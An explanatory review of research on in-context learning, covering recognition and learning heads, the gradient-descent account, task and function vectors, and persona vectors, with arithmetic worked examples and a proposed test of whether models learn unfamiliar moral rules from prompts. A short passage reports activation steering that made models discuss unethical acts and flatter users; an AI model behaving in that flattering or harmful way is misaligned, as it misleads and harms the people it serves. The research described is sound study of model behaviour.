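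However, abstract labels are a limited test of learning. Two labels can be assigned in only two ways, so the examples have to supply just one bit of information. Six labels could be assigned in 720 ways, which would require about 9.5 bits. The model still relies on its weights to judge whether a review is favourable, so it learns only a new name for a distinction it could already draw. Learning an unfamiliar value would require a new distinction. Wei and colleagues came closer to testing this with linear classification, in which a weighted sum of the inputs determines the label and the model has to learn a new boundary. Their largest models could do this, although Llama-3-8B later failed to learn a random mathematical rule with ten labels.

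### Recognition heads and learning heads

If recognition and learning are different processes, they may depend on different parts of the network. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for those parts among the attention heads. Attention heads gather information from earlier words and add it to the hidden state, the list of numbers that the model computes at each position in the text. To choose the next word, the model compares the final hidden state with a stored vector for each word in its vocabulary, and a better match makes the word more probable.

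The stored vectors for "positive" and "negative" define a plane within the much larger space of possible hidden states. Let a be the vector that a head adds, and let P project a vector onto the plane. The head's recognition score is

R = ‖P a‖

or the length of the part of a that lies in the plane. A head with a high score is mostly concerned with the possible labels, whichever one is right. The learning score is

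L = average over wrong labels y′ of [ a · (w_y* − w_y′) ] / ‖P a‖

where w_y* is the stored vector for the correct label and w_y′ the one for a wrong label. The top of the fraction measures how far the head favours the right label over the wrong ones. Dividing by R removes the effect of how strongly the head promotes labels in general. If we picture the hidden state as an arrow, recognition heads tilt it towards the plane, and learning heads rotate it within the plane towards the right label.

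Yang and colleagues then removed the heads' contributions (ablated them) and averaged the results over seven datasets. Without the top 3% of recognition heads, the share of Llama-3-8B's answers that were one of the possible labels, right or wrong, fell from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy collapsed too. Without the top 3% of learning heads, that share fell by only about 10% while accuracy fell by about 30%, so the model still usually answered with a label such as "positive" or "negative" but chose the wrong one more often.

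Two further tests support the division. When the researchers shuffled the letters of the example texts, so that nothing could be learned from them, ablating the learning heads made almost no difference, but ablating the recognition heads still greatly reduced performance. When they replaced the labels with arbitrary ones such as "0" and "1", ablating the original recognition heads had much less effect, but the learning heads remained important.

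The name "learning heads" may overstate what these heads do, because the score picks out heads that favour the correct label, regardless of where the model got the mapping. With ordinary labels, such a head could be applying what the model learned about film reviews in pretraining, which Pan and colleagues would call recognition. These heads also attend mostly to the new question rather than to the example labels. Their importance with arbitrary labels is better evidence of learning, because the model has to get those label names from the prompt.

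Values also tend to show up in free writing, which has no short list of labels. When the researchers combined the heads' outputs into task vectors and added these to prompts without examples, the recognition heads worked better for classification, but the learning heads worked better for writing film reviews with a given sentiment. So recognising a character may not use the same heads as recognising a set of labels.

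### From film reviews to moral verdicts

A model can recognise a cautious adviser from the replies alone, even if they are matched to the wrong questions. Suppose a prompt has two questions with replies. One is about investing in a friend's restaurant, and the advice is to start with a small sum. The other is about leaving a job, and the advice is to wait for a written offer. If we swap the replies, they make poor answers, but both still sound like the same careful person. The model can then use what it knows about caution to answer a question about a mountain walk.

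An unfamiliar moral rule might be that people owe something in return for a favour only if they did *not* ask for it. Under this rule, someone whose neighbour mows her lawn unprompted owes him, but someone who begs a colleague to cover a shift owes nothing. Here, however, shuffling the verdicts "owed" and "not owed" among the cases would remove the rule from the examples, even though the cases and verdicts stayed the same. The model would probably fall back on ordinary morality, by which we do owe the colleague.

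A scrambling test for values could compare a model's judgments of new cases after no examples, examples with the proper verdicts, and the same examples with the verdicts shuffled. One-word verdicts would avoid the gibberish that shuffling sentences can produce. If the model learns the rule from the examples, it should apply it only after seeing the proper verdicts, and its accuracy should rise with more examples. The test could also reverse every verdict. The reversed rule (people owe for favours they asked for) is close to what most people believe, so if the model learned it from four examples and the strange rule from forty, the difference would show how much pretraining had contributed. Some of the new cases should be far from lawns and shifts, such as a country that receives aid it never requested, to test whether the model has a general tendency.

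Albrecht, Kitanidis and Fetterman (2022), in *Despite "super-human" performance, current LLMs are unsuited for decisions about ethics*, ran a simpler version on familiar moral judgments. They used one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, a benchmark in which each action is either wrong or not wrong. With random labels in the examples, GPT-3 was right 80.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With true labels, an earlier version of the largest GPT-3 scored 85.8% and a later one 92.5%. Most of the model's accuracy therefore didn't depend on matching each example with its correct label. Its accuracy was also very sensitive to wording, and it could correctly accept pouring hot coffee into a cup but condemn someone who "dumped the burning hot coffee into the cup".

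No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have scrambled the pairing of moral cases and verdicts. Familiar cases would no longer be much use for such a test. In *ProMoral-Bench* (2026), GPT-4.1 scored 94.6% on ETHICS without examples and 95.2% with them, so the examples added only 0.6 percentage points that scrambling could remove.

In the closest recent experiment, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026, *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*) asked models which of two groups to save from death. Some prompts contained three examples in which, say, right-handed people were saved although they were fewer, and others contained three that favoured left-handed people in the same way. Turning on the models' step-by-step reasoning increased the influence of such examples by 223%, while it weakened the influence of emotional appeals and stated user preferences.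 The written reasoning suggests that this happened because the models looked for a rationale behind the examples. Grok, for instance, identified the pattern and then searched for a hypothesis on which right-handed people would be worth more.

Hardly anyone believes that right-handed lives matter more, so this comes close to an unfamiliar moral rule. But the examples changed both which group was smaller and which was saved, so the experiment didn't isolate the pairing. The models also seem to have treated the examples as clues to the task's hidden rule, as someone solving a puzzle would, without coming to care about handedness. Blandfort and colleagues say they did not directly measure the models' values.

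*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found much less learning. It gave models 20 of a person's own decisions about who should receive a kidney and asked them to predict that person's other decisions. The examples brought little or no systematic improvement. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions reached 82% accuracy, or 76% when people could also be undecided, so the examples contained enough information. The results may differ from those of the handedness experiment because "save the right-handed" depends on one feature, whereas people probably weigh several features when deciding who should receive a kidney.

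The strange rule about favours may also be harder to learn because it contradicts ordinary morality. *Task Schema and Binding* (2025) notes that models readily learn arbitrary mappings from a prompt but struggle to adopt the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. If moral beliefs work the same way, a model should learn the rule about favours less easily than a rule on a subject where pretraining gave it no beliefs.

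### Whether learning is recognition at a higher level

Pan and colleagues caution that a model that seems to learn a new mapping may be connecting the pattern in the examples to a concept from pretraining, which they suggest could count as an advanced form of task recognition. Pretraining text contains many codes, map legends and answer keys, so a model might recognise that numbers are standing in for categories and then work out which number stands for which category.

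This is very likely part of what happens, but the model is still learning something new. The researchers assigned the numbers at random for each prompt, so the weights couldn't have contained the assignment. *ICL CIPHERS* (2025) offers a way to measure this kind of learning. It replaces certain words in the examples, either with the same substitute every time or with a new random one at each occurrence. Only the consistent version can be decoded. A model might recognise in both versions that words have been replaced, so any advantage on the consistent one has to come from learning the particular substitutions.

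It is more useful to ask how much of the content came from the examples than whether the model used a general procedure from pretraining. If using any such procedure counted as recognition, no experiment could show that a model had learned something. By that standard, a child who already knows how to follow rules wouldn't learn the rules of chess either. With two abstract labels, the examples provide one bit of the content, and with the strange rule about favours they would provide the rule itself, although the ideas of asking and owing would still come from pretraining.

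Recognition may also work for more than familiar tasks. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) identified a recognition circuit in trained networks and found that it could handle new tasks perfectly if the network was large enough and its training diverse enough. Finding that a model relies on recognition therefore wouldn't prove that it already had the value in question.

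Examples in a prompt for aligned behaviour need more care when the value is unfamiliar to the model. If the aim is ordinary caution, a few badly matched replies should do little harm, and adding more examples gains little once the model has recognised the adviser. An unfamiliar value would need a capable model and many correctly judged cases. Mistakes in those cases would weaken the model's only evidence for the rule, and the model could go back to ordinary morality without any obvious sign that the prompt had failed.

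## The gradient-descent account, in which examples train a model inside the model

To train a network by gradient descent, developers measure how wrong its predictions are, work out how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce it. A prompt leaves the weights unchanged, but according to the gradient-descent account, its examples train a much smaller model inside the network's activations. This would explain how the network could learn a rule that its weights don't contain, such as the rule that people owe something only for favours they didn't ask for.

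### One training step, done by attention

Suppose the small model has a single weight, w, and predicts an output by multiplying the input by w. The prompt gives the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and asks for the output that goes with 3. Doubling explains both pairs, so the answer should be 6. Training starts from w = 0 and measures the error as

L(w) = ½ Σᵢ (w xᵢ − yᵢ)²

One step of gradient descent with step size η then changes the weight by

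Δw = η Σᵢ (yᵢ − w xᵢ) xᵢ

When w is 0, the errors in brackets are the outputs, 2 and 4. The sum is 2 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 10, and a step size of 0.2 moves the weight from 0 to 2. An input of 3 now yields 6.

Attention can produce the same answer without computing w. An attention head scores each earlier position by how well it matches the current one, and gathers information from each in proportion to its score. Here the score is the earlier input times the new input, and the information is the error.

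| Example | Error at w = 0 | Training: error × old input | Attention: old input × 3 | Attention: error × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| (2, 4) | 4 | 8 | 6 | 24 |
| Sum | | 10 | | 30 |
| Sum × 0.2 | | weight of 2, so 3 gives 6 | | 6 |

The results must agree, because both methods multiply the same numbers in a different order. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proved that this works for inputs and outputs with any number of dimensions. They wrote down weights with which one layer of linear attention performs exactly one gradient step, and a stack of such layers performs several. (They average the error over the examples, so their step size for these two pairs would be 0.4.)

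Linear attention leaves out the softmax, which turns the scores into positive proportions that add up to one. With a softmax, the scores of 3 and 6 would become about 5% and 95%, and the head would return 3.9. A weighted average of 2 and 4 can't reach 6 without further rescaling. In parallel work, *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) proved a similar result for transformers that keep the softmax, although their construction needs several layers for each step.

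### What networks trained on regression do

These proofs show that a transformer could work this way, but training might never produce one that does. To find out, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear-attention layer on a stream of regression problems, each with ten examples and a new rule. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) had already described a similar test, in which transformers were trained on linear functions of 20 variables. Apart from scale, the trained weights in von Oswald's layer matched the constructed ones so closely that averaging the two sets produced a layer with the same error.

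The trained layer also made the mistakes that gradient descent makes. A step size that works for small inputs overshoots on large ones. If the prompt contained (2, 4) and (4, 8), for example, a step size of 0.2 would move the weight to 8, giving an answer of 24 for 3 instead of 6. When von Oswald and colleagues used inputs outside the training range, the layer's error rose steeply, and so did the error of a real gradient step. This match in errors is better evidence than a match in correct answers, since many methods would get the easy cases right.

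The construction needs each input and its output at the same position, but in a text they are separate words. The researchers trained a two-layer network on alternating inputs and outputs. Its first layer learned to combine neighbouring positions, and the network's performance then jumped to the level of one gradient step. The inner training thus depends on which output goes with which input. If we swap the outputs in the worked example to get the pairs (1, 4) and (2, 2), the step gives a weight of 1.6 and an answer of 4.8.

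The account fits larger networks less well. Deeper networks beat plain gradient descent with the same number of steps, and von Oswald and colleagues needed a variant that also transforms the inputs to describe them. Akyürek and colleagues trained a sixteen-layer network on noise-free problems and found that it agreed closely with least squares, the exact best fit, and much less well with a single gradient step. As they made their networks wider and deeper, the predictions approached those of an ideal Bayesian. So even on regression, gradient descent describes small networks best, and the Bayesian account fits large ones just as well.

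### Whether language models do the same

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, extended the idea to language models. If we again leave out the softmax, the output of an attention head is

(W₀ + ΔW) q, where ΔW = Σᵢ vᵢ kᵢᵀ

Here q represents the current position, W₀ is what the head would apply with no examples in the prompt, and each word of the examples contributes a vector kᵢ, used for scoring, and a vector vᵢ, which carries information. The examples enter the formula exactly as a change in weights would.

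The researchers compared prompting with fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the model's weights. They used the same examples for both, up to 32, and tested two GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights. Of the questions that each model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards, prompting led the smaller model to answer 86% correctly and the larger model 89%, on average over six classification tasks.

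Much of this overlap may reflect how well the prompts worked. On one sentiment dataset, the smaller model with examples in its prompt was right on 92.7% of all the questions and 91.8% of those that fine-tuning had corrected. Fine-tuning had raised accuracy only from 70.5% to 73.9%. The changes that prompting and fine-tuning made inside the models were slightly similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.19 in the smaller model and 0.23 in the larger, on a scale where random changes scored about 0 and identical directions would score 1. This is far below the near-perfect match in the regression experiments.

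Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that we can learn little about real language models from the constructions. The regression networks were trained on exactly the kind of prompts they were later tested on, while a language model is trained on ordinary text. The constructed weights also differ from real ones. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, more than 99.99% of the entries in the matrices that compute the attention scores would have to be zero, but the real matrices have far fewer entries near zero. GPT-J's ability to learn from examples also stayed about the same during a period of pretraining when its weights kept changing, so the ability can't depend on one special setting of them.

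Their argument from order is harder to answer. A gradient step on all the examples at once gives the same result in any order. If (2, 4) comes before (1, 2) in the prompt, for instance, the products still sum to 10. But reordering eight examples in the prompt noticeably changed LLaMA-7B's predictions about the topics of news articles. Order had less effect when the researchers fine-tuned the model on the examples instead, even with methods that can depend on order. This rules out an exact match with a single step on the whole set, although an inner learner that gave recent examples more weight could still be sensitive to order.

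Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on up to eight examples and compared its predictions with those of the prompted model. The two differed in accuracy and in which words they made most probable. Fine-tuning on eight examples gave 42% accuracy on the news task, and fine-tuning on 512 gave only 69%. But the fine-tuning made 200 passes over the examples, whereas the constructions perform about one step per layer. Fine-tuned versions of the model with different settings also disagreed with one another, so disagreement with the prompted model isn't surprising. The researchers also couldn't search every part of the network for an inner model. They conclude that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis", which seems right for the models they tested.

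### A change of weights equivalent to any prompt

Later work dropped the assumption of linear attention. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, consider a transformer block, in which an attention layer passes its output to a small network that begins by multiplying it by a weight matrix W. Let a be the attention layer's output at the question when the examples are absent, and a′ its output when they are present. With the examples, the small network starts from Wa′. It would start from the same place without them if we added to W the matrix

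ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

because multiplying this matrix by a gives W(a′ − a), which is exactly the missing part. With single numbers, let W be 3, a be 2 and a′ be 5. The examples lead to 3 × 5 = 15. The formula gives ΔW = 3 × 3 × 2 / 4 = 4.5, and (3 + 4.5) × 2 is also 15.

The added matrix is one column multiplied by one row, so it has rank 1. It changes how the block processes inputs along a and doesn't affect inputs perpendicular to a. The theorem requires only that a isn't zero.

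The identity holds for any prompt, whether it contains sixteen honest answers, a shopping list or random characters. It also holds for any weights, including the random ones a network has before training. The theorem therefore can't show on its own that a model learns anything useful from its examples.

Dherin and colleagues also rewrite the successive weight changes, one for each word of the prompt, as steps of gradient descent. But they point out that any sequence of additions can be written this way if we choose the error measure to suit it, so the evidence for learning has to come from experiments. In a transformer trained on regression, they found that the implied weight changes pointed in nearly the same direction as those from real fine-tuning and reduced the error in a similar way.

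The weight change is also different for each question, because a and a′ depend on the question. A prompt full of honest answers is therefore equivalent to a slightly different network for each word of the reply, not to one fixed, more honest network. Dherin and colleagues tried to replace these changes with a single fixed one, fitted to a sample of up to 100 questions. In a one-block transformer trained on regression, the fixed change worked better on new questions as the sample grew. If a single change also worked for prompts that demonstrate a character, it would suggest that the examples had produced one stable tendency rather than a separate adjustment for every question.

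Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the theorem to every position in the text and every block of the network. Their version also covers the layer normalisation and skip connections (routes that carry a layer's input around it) used in practical transformers. They checked it on a five-layer transformer trained on regression. The result applies to the prediction of one word, not yet to a whole reply. It brings the identity closer to real language models, but the identity holds equally for useless prompts.

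### How many tasks a network needs before it can learn new ones

Whether a network can learn something new from its prompt depends heavily on how varied its pretraining was. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) pretrained transformers on fixed sets of up to about a million regression tasks, then tested them on tasks outside those sets. In the main experiments, each task was a rule with eight weights, and each prompt had up to sixteen slightly noisy examples.

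They compared the networks with two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor is a Bayesian whose prior contains only the pretraining tasks, with weights w₁, w₂ and so on. It estimates the weights of the current task as

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢ wᵢ, where pᵢ ∝ exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

and σ² is the amount of noise. A task counts for more the better it fits the examples. The generalising predictor is ridge regression, which is what Bayesian inference yields when the prior is a bell curve over every possible set of weights:

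ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Here X and y hold the inputs and outputs of the examples. Take the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) again, with the noise level of 0.25 that the researchers used, and suppose that pretraining contained only the weights 1 and 5. The memorising predictor becomes almost certain that the weight is 1 and answers 3. Ridge regression estimates the weight as 10 / 5.25, or about 1.9, and answers 5.7. (It falls a little short of 6 because its prior favours small weights.)

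Networks pretrained on up to about 64 tasks behaved like the memorising predictor, doing well on familiar tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks they moved towards ridge regression. The researchers found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. A little below it, more pretraining on the same tasks moved the networks away from ridge regression, but above it, more pretraining moved them closer. With 32,768 tasks, a network did as well as ridge regression even on rules halfway between two familiar ones.

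When Raventós and colleagues made the tasks more complex by raising the number of weights in each from 8 to 32, the threshold rose only from about 16,000 tasks to about 65,000, although the volume of possible tasks grows exponentially. The network therefore doesn't need to have seen most of the possible tasks. It also did more than slightly blur the tasks it knew, since it outperformed a memorising predictor blurred by the best possible amount.

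This changes how much we should infer from the failure on unseen concepts in GINC, the artificial dataset of Xie and colleagues. GINC's five concepts aren't comparable with regression tasks, but the failure may reflect the dataset's lack of variety rather than a general limit on what examples can teach.

The memorising predictor has the lower error on the training data, so it's odd that training ever produces anything else. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain it as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. A memorising predictor needs a longer description for every task it stores, while a generalising one has the same short description however many tasks there are. In their model, the log odds in favour of memorising, after N steps of training on D tasks, are

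η(N, D) = γ N^(1−α) ΔL(D) − ΔK(D)^β

The first term is the memorising predictor's advantage in accuracy, which counts for more as training goes on. The second is the penalty for that predictor's extra complexity, which grows with the number of tasks. The researchers fitted only the constants α, β and γ, and the model then explained about 97% of the variation in the networks' predictions on regression.

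If this is right, a network can also lose the ability to learn new tasks. With a moderate number of tasks, the networks first generalised and then drifted into memorising as training continued. Wider networks memorised more. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute the claim that, beyond the threshold, training only brings a network closer to the generalising predictor. They trained networks to estimate the contents of urns from draws of coloured balls, and found a slow drift towards memorising even with many tasks. But the drift took disproportionately longer as the number of tasks grew, and might never finish if the memorising and generalising predictors gave nearly the same answers.

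It isn't clear where language models fall on this scale. Raventós and colleagues note that we don't know how to divide a body of text into tasks or count them. For example, a million novels might express a million outlooks on life, or a few dozen that novelists keep reusing.

### When learning becomes a kind of locating

A network that answers 5.7 seems to have learned the weight 1.9 from its examples, since no pretraining task had that weight. But we could equally say that it located 1.9 among the weights it already allowed for, because ridge regression is Bayesian inference with a prior over every possible weight. Wurgaft and colleagues similarly think that whether in-context learning is Bayesian depends on the assumptions we make about the prior.

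With a broad enough prior, then, learning from examples is a kind of locating. The useful question is which values the model's prior covers and how finely it separates them. No evidence can raise a prior of zero, so the model can't reach a value its prior excludes, and it can distinguish a value from similar ones only if the prior separates them finely enough.

The shopkeeper who promised to keep a dying rival's name on the sign shows the difference. If the support contains devotion to family only as a whole character, the examples lead to the family loyalist, who repaints the sign. If respect for promises to the dead can vary separately from respect for promises to the living, the support includes someone who keeps the rival's name on the sign, even if no author described such a person. Pretraining would have supplied both kinds of respect, and the examples would have set how much each counts.

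Even a continuous prior has limits. Ridge regression allows for every linear rule but no others, so it would fit a straight line to points from a curve, much as Wang and colleagues' network did after training on linear functions.

The number of examples a model needs can show how much it is learning. Picking out one of 64 known tasks takes six bits, which about three examples could supply at the noise level above. Working out eight unknown weights takes at least eight examples without noise, and more with it. A value that appears fully formed after three examples was probably already in the model's weights as a unit. If the value takes dozens of examples to appear and improves steadily, the model is more likely to be assembling it.

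### The prediction for values

We can apply the arithmetic of the gradient step to the rule that people owe something only for favours they didn't ask for. Let the input be +1 for a requested favour and −1 for an unrequested one, and let the output be +1 for "owed" and −1 for "not owed". This rule is then a weight of −1. Suppose the model starts from the opposite rule, a weight of +1, which is closer to ordinary morality. With a step size of 0.25, one step on two cases judged by the new rule, one of each kind, brings the weight down to 0. One step on four such cases would bring it to −1. If the model had started at a weight of 0, favouring neither verdict, two cases would have taken it to −0.5, which already gives the new rule's verdicts.

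If this account is right, enough consistent examples can teach a disposition that pretraining never contained, though more are needed when the disposition contradicts what the model has already learned. The pairing of situation and response should also matter. If two of the four verdicts are swapped, one of each kind, the weight ends at 0, and the model no longer judges by whether anyone asked. A model that only recognised the task from the same shuffled prompt would keep its weight of +1 and go on applying the ordinary rule. The scrambling test could distinguish these outcomes.

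How far the new value spreads depends on how the network represents each situation. In the attention calculation, each example influences the output in proportion to how similar its input is to the new one. Von Oswald and colleagues showed that if an earlier layer processes the inputs, attention compares the processed versions. A case about a mown lawn would then affect a verdict about foreign aid only if the network represents both as unrequested favours. The network must have learned that feature in pretraining, because without it no number of examples could teach the rule.

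The account is less able to explain why censored models became franker about Tiananmen after sixteen honest answers on unrelated subjects. In gradient descent, an example changes a model only by correcting an error. If the weight in the worked example had already been 2, the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) would have changed nothing. If a model would already have said that watermelon seeds pass through the gut, that example should teach it little, and little of that should carry over to a question as different as one about a massacre. Evidence about the speaker, or the loosening effect of a long prompt, explains the result better than an inner gradient step does.

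## Task vectors and persona vectors, in which many examples become one direction

On the vector account, a model draws a pattern from its examples and adds it to whatever it computes next. A pattern for honesty would therefore affect every later answer, whatever the subject. This can explain why honest answers about watermelon seeds made censored models franker about Tiananmen, which is harder to explain as the result of an inner gradient step. Researchers first found such patterns for simple tasks and later for character traits.

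### Taking the task out of the prompt

Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a language model answers "Yellow". Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, asked whether the model does this in two stages, by reducing the examples to a rule and then applying the rule. They wrote the idea as

T([S, x]) = f(x; A(S))

Here T([S, x]) is the model's ordinary answer to question x after examples S. The first stage, A, turns the examples into a vector without using the question. The second stage, f, uses that vector to answer the question without access to the examples.

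An ordinary run mixes the stages, so the researchers separated them. They gave the model the examples followed by a dummy question, "Plum →", and copied the hidden state at the last arrow after a chosen layer. This copy is the task vector. They then gave the model "Corn →" without examples and replaced the arrow's hidden state at the same layer with the task vector. The remaining layers ran as usual. Because the vector came from a prompt about plums, it can't have contained the colour of corn.

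Hendel and colleagues tried this on 18 tasks with one-token answers, such as giving a country's capital or a noun's plural, using LLaMA, GPT-J and Pythia models. The vector kept around 80 to 90% of the accuracy the models had with examples in the prompt. Without examples or a vector, they reached only 10 to 20%. The vector also overrode conflicting examples in the prompt. When the prompt showed verbs changing from present to past but the inserted vector came from a prompt about "-ing" forms, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time.

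The researchers also checked which vocabulary words each vector matched best. For French-to-English translation, these included "English" and "translate", although neither word was in the prompt. This suggests that the examples activated a concept of translation the model already had.

### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built their vectors from attention heads instead of copying a whole hidden state. To find the right heads, they gave a model examples with shuffled answers, so that the prompt no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on properly matched examples and measured how much more probable the correct answer became. In GPT-J they kept the ten most effective of the model's 448 heads. The function vector for a task is the sum of those heads' average outputs on it. (Yang,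 Cho and Inoue later made vectors from their recognition and learning heads in much the same way.)

Adding the vector to a hidden state in GPT-J, with no examples in the prompt, raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. In the largest Llama 2 model, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions the models could answer with ten examples, so they measure how much of that ability the vector recovers. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J gave an antonym 0.3% of the time without the antonym vector and 68% of the time with it.

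The vectors had much less effect when the researchers added them in late layers. Todd and colleagues infer that a function vector triggers a procedure in the layers that follow, rather than performing the task itself. If so, it works a little like a name. The antonym vector would contain no list of opposites, just as the name "Gandhi" contains no moral philosophy, and the model would get both from its weights.

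### Many examples blended into one

Both experiments used models already trained on huge amounts of text. In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on artificial tasks to see whether task vectors would still form. The vectors did form, but the task information was often weak and spread over several places. On linear regression, a model using an extracted vector had an average squared error of about 0.25, compared with 1.2 for random predictions, but it did better when given the examples themselves. Deeper models tended to have less distinct vectors. An extra training objective that rewarded the model for answering from the vector alone strengthened the vectors.

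In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) conjecture that a task vector acts as a single example, formed as a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt. When they changed the examples one at a time in a real language model, the later ones affected the vector more.

This conjecture has a consequence for what a vector can do. Let X and Y hold the inputs and outputs of the examples, and let β hold the weights. The blended example then has the input Xβ and the output Yβ. If the model takes one gradient step from zero on this example, it arrives at the rule

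W = (Yβ)(Xβ)ᵀ

W has rank 1, so whatever input we give it, the output is a multiple of Yβ.

In the prompt "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", the task is to swap the case of each letter. If we ignore which letter it is, we can write lower case as (1, 0) and upper case as (0, 1). The gradient step gives a rule that swaps the two numbers when it uses one example of each kind and keeps them separate. Averaging the two examples gives a single example whose input and output are both (½, ½).

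| New letter | Input | Correct output | Examples kept separate | Examples blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (¼, ¼) |
| D | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (¼, ¼) |

The blended example gives the same undecided answer for both letters. If "a → A" gets three quarters of the weight, the model just answers in upper case every time. A negative weight on one example would work here, because it treats the two cases as opposites. Dong and colleagues prove that a rank-1 rule can swap two items exactly only if they are identical or negatives of each other.

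Llama-7B behaved much as this predicts. Its task vectors converted letters to upper case with 91% accuracy and to lower case with 99%. On the mixed task, the model was right every time with ten examples in the prompt but only 55% of the time with the vector, when it usually produced the right letter but guessed the case. The exceptions also fit the theory. The vector reached 98% accuracy on copying the input and 73% on antonyms, which may be close to negatives of each other inside the model.

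The theory explains less well why the vectors succeed on one-way tasks. Strictly, a rank-1 rule couldn't turn 26 lower-case letters into 26 different capitals either, since all its outputs are multiples of one vector. The model must be getting the capitals from its weights, with the vector doing little more than indicating the task. That agrees with Todd and colleagues' view of vectors as triggers.

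### What a single vector leaves out

A more recent experiment shows how much of the examples' effect a fixed vector misses. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, start from an identity that holds exactly for every attention head:

u = w u′ + b

Here u is the head's output with examples in the prompt, and u′ is what its output would be if it ignored them. The share of attention left for everything else is w, and b is what the examples contribute to the output. If 40% of the head's attention goes to the examples, u is 60% of u′ plus b. A task vector only adds or substitutes something, whereas examples in the prompt also scale down what the head computes about the current question, by the factor w.

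Xiong and colleagues averaged w and b over a set of prompts and reused the averages when the examples were gone. They called the result a task operator. On Qwen3-8B, its accuracy was much closer to that of the full prompt on tasks that depend on the whole input:

| Task | No examples | Eight examples | Task vector | Task operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convert to upper case | 0% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
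| Reverse a sequence | 0% | 67% | 9% | 60% |
| Remove duplicates | 0% | 77% | 9% | 66% |
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 59% | 91% | 74% | 79% |

The operator also acts at more positions in the text. For conversion to upper case, nearly all the effect came from the fixed parts of the prompt, such as the words around the question. Reversing a sequence also depended on the positions of the items. Function vectors scored 57% on removing duplicates, which was better than task vectors, but only 21% on reversal.

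So a model's summary of its examples can be fairly compact without being a single direction. This matters for values, because much of the research on character looks for single directions.

### From tasks to traits

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that tracks and controls a character trait. Researchers compute it from a contrast. Anthropic describes an automated method that starts from a trait and a short description of it, such as "evil", and generates prompts that elicit either the trait or its opposite. The vector is

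v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻

where h̄⁺ is the average activation over replies that show the trait and h̄⁻ the average over replies that don't. Suppose that, on two of the many numbers in a hidden state, the evil replies average (5, 2) and the harmless ones (1, 2). The difference is (4, 0). Whatever the two sets of replies have in common, such as being in English, cancels out.

Adding a multiple of v to the model's activations while it writes is a form of activation steering. Bigelow and colleagues have since combined this method with example answers. In Anthropic's tests, steering with the evil vector made models talk about unethical acts, and a sycophancy vector made them flatter the user. These effects extended well beyond one kind of question. Beckmann and Butlin describe persona vectors as organising a model's dispositional profiles, which fits the definition of a value more closely than anything a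 task vector does.

Prompts and training also move activations along these directions. Anthropic's researchers wrote system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation) that encouraged or discouraged a trait to varying degrees. They could measure how strongly a prompt activated the trait's vector before the model wrote anything, and the stronger the activation, the more of the trait the reply tended to show. They could also use how strongly a set of training data activated the vectors to predict which traits the data would produce. Marks and colleagues report that in-context examples of a trait shift activations along the same vectors.

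An experiment on training gives the most direct evidence that these directions affect how a model acquires a trait. Anthropic's researchers trained models on data that would normally make them more evil, while adding the evil vector. The models picked up less of the trait than they would have without the vector. The researchers suggest that because the vector already supplied the shift, training didn't have to change the weights as much to produce it.

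### Directions that formed in pretraining

If examples select a character from those the model learned in pretraining, the directions should exist before post-training. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for these directions in 17 saved copies of the base model OLMo-3-7B. Since a base model doesn't follow instructions, they described a character called Alex, who "operates with intent to cause harm", and had the model continue a sentence about Alex finding a neighbour's lost wallet. A second description made Alex harmless.

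Vectors extracted after only 0.22% of pretraining already worked. They could also steer the finished assistant, although their cosine similarity to the final base model's vectors was only about 0.3. Results were similar for a second model, Apertus-8B, except that most of its evil vectors had almost no effect after post-training. Traits developed at different rates. The evil vector reached nearly its full strength after about 12 billion tokens (words or word fragments), while the humour vector barely worked even at the end of pretraining.

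The effects were reliable but modest. In one comparison on the base model, steering raised the average score for evil from about 2 to about 14 out of 100. The study covered only four traits, all common in ordinary text. It is good evidence that post-training didn't create the directions for cruelty and rudeness, but it provides little evidence about values that hardly anyone has written about.

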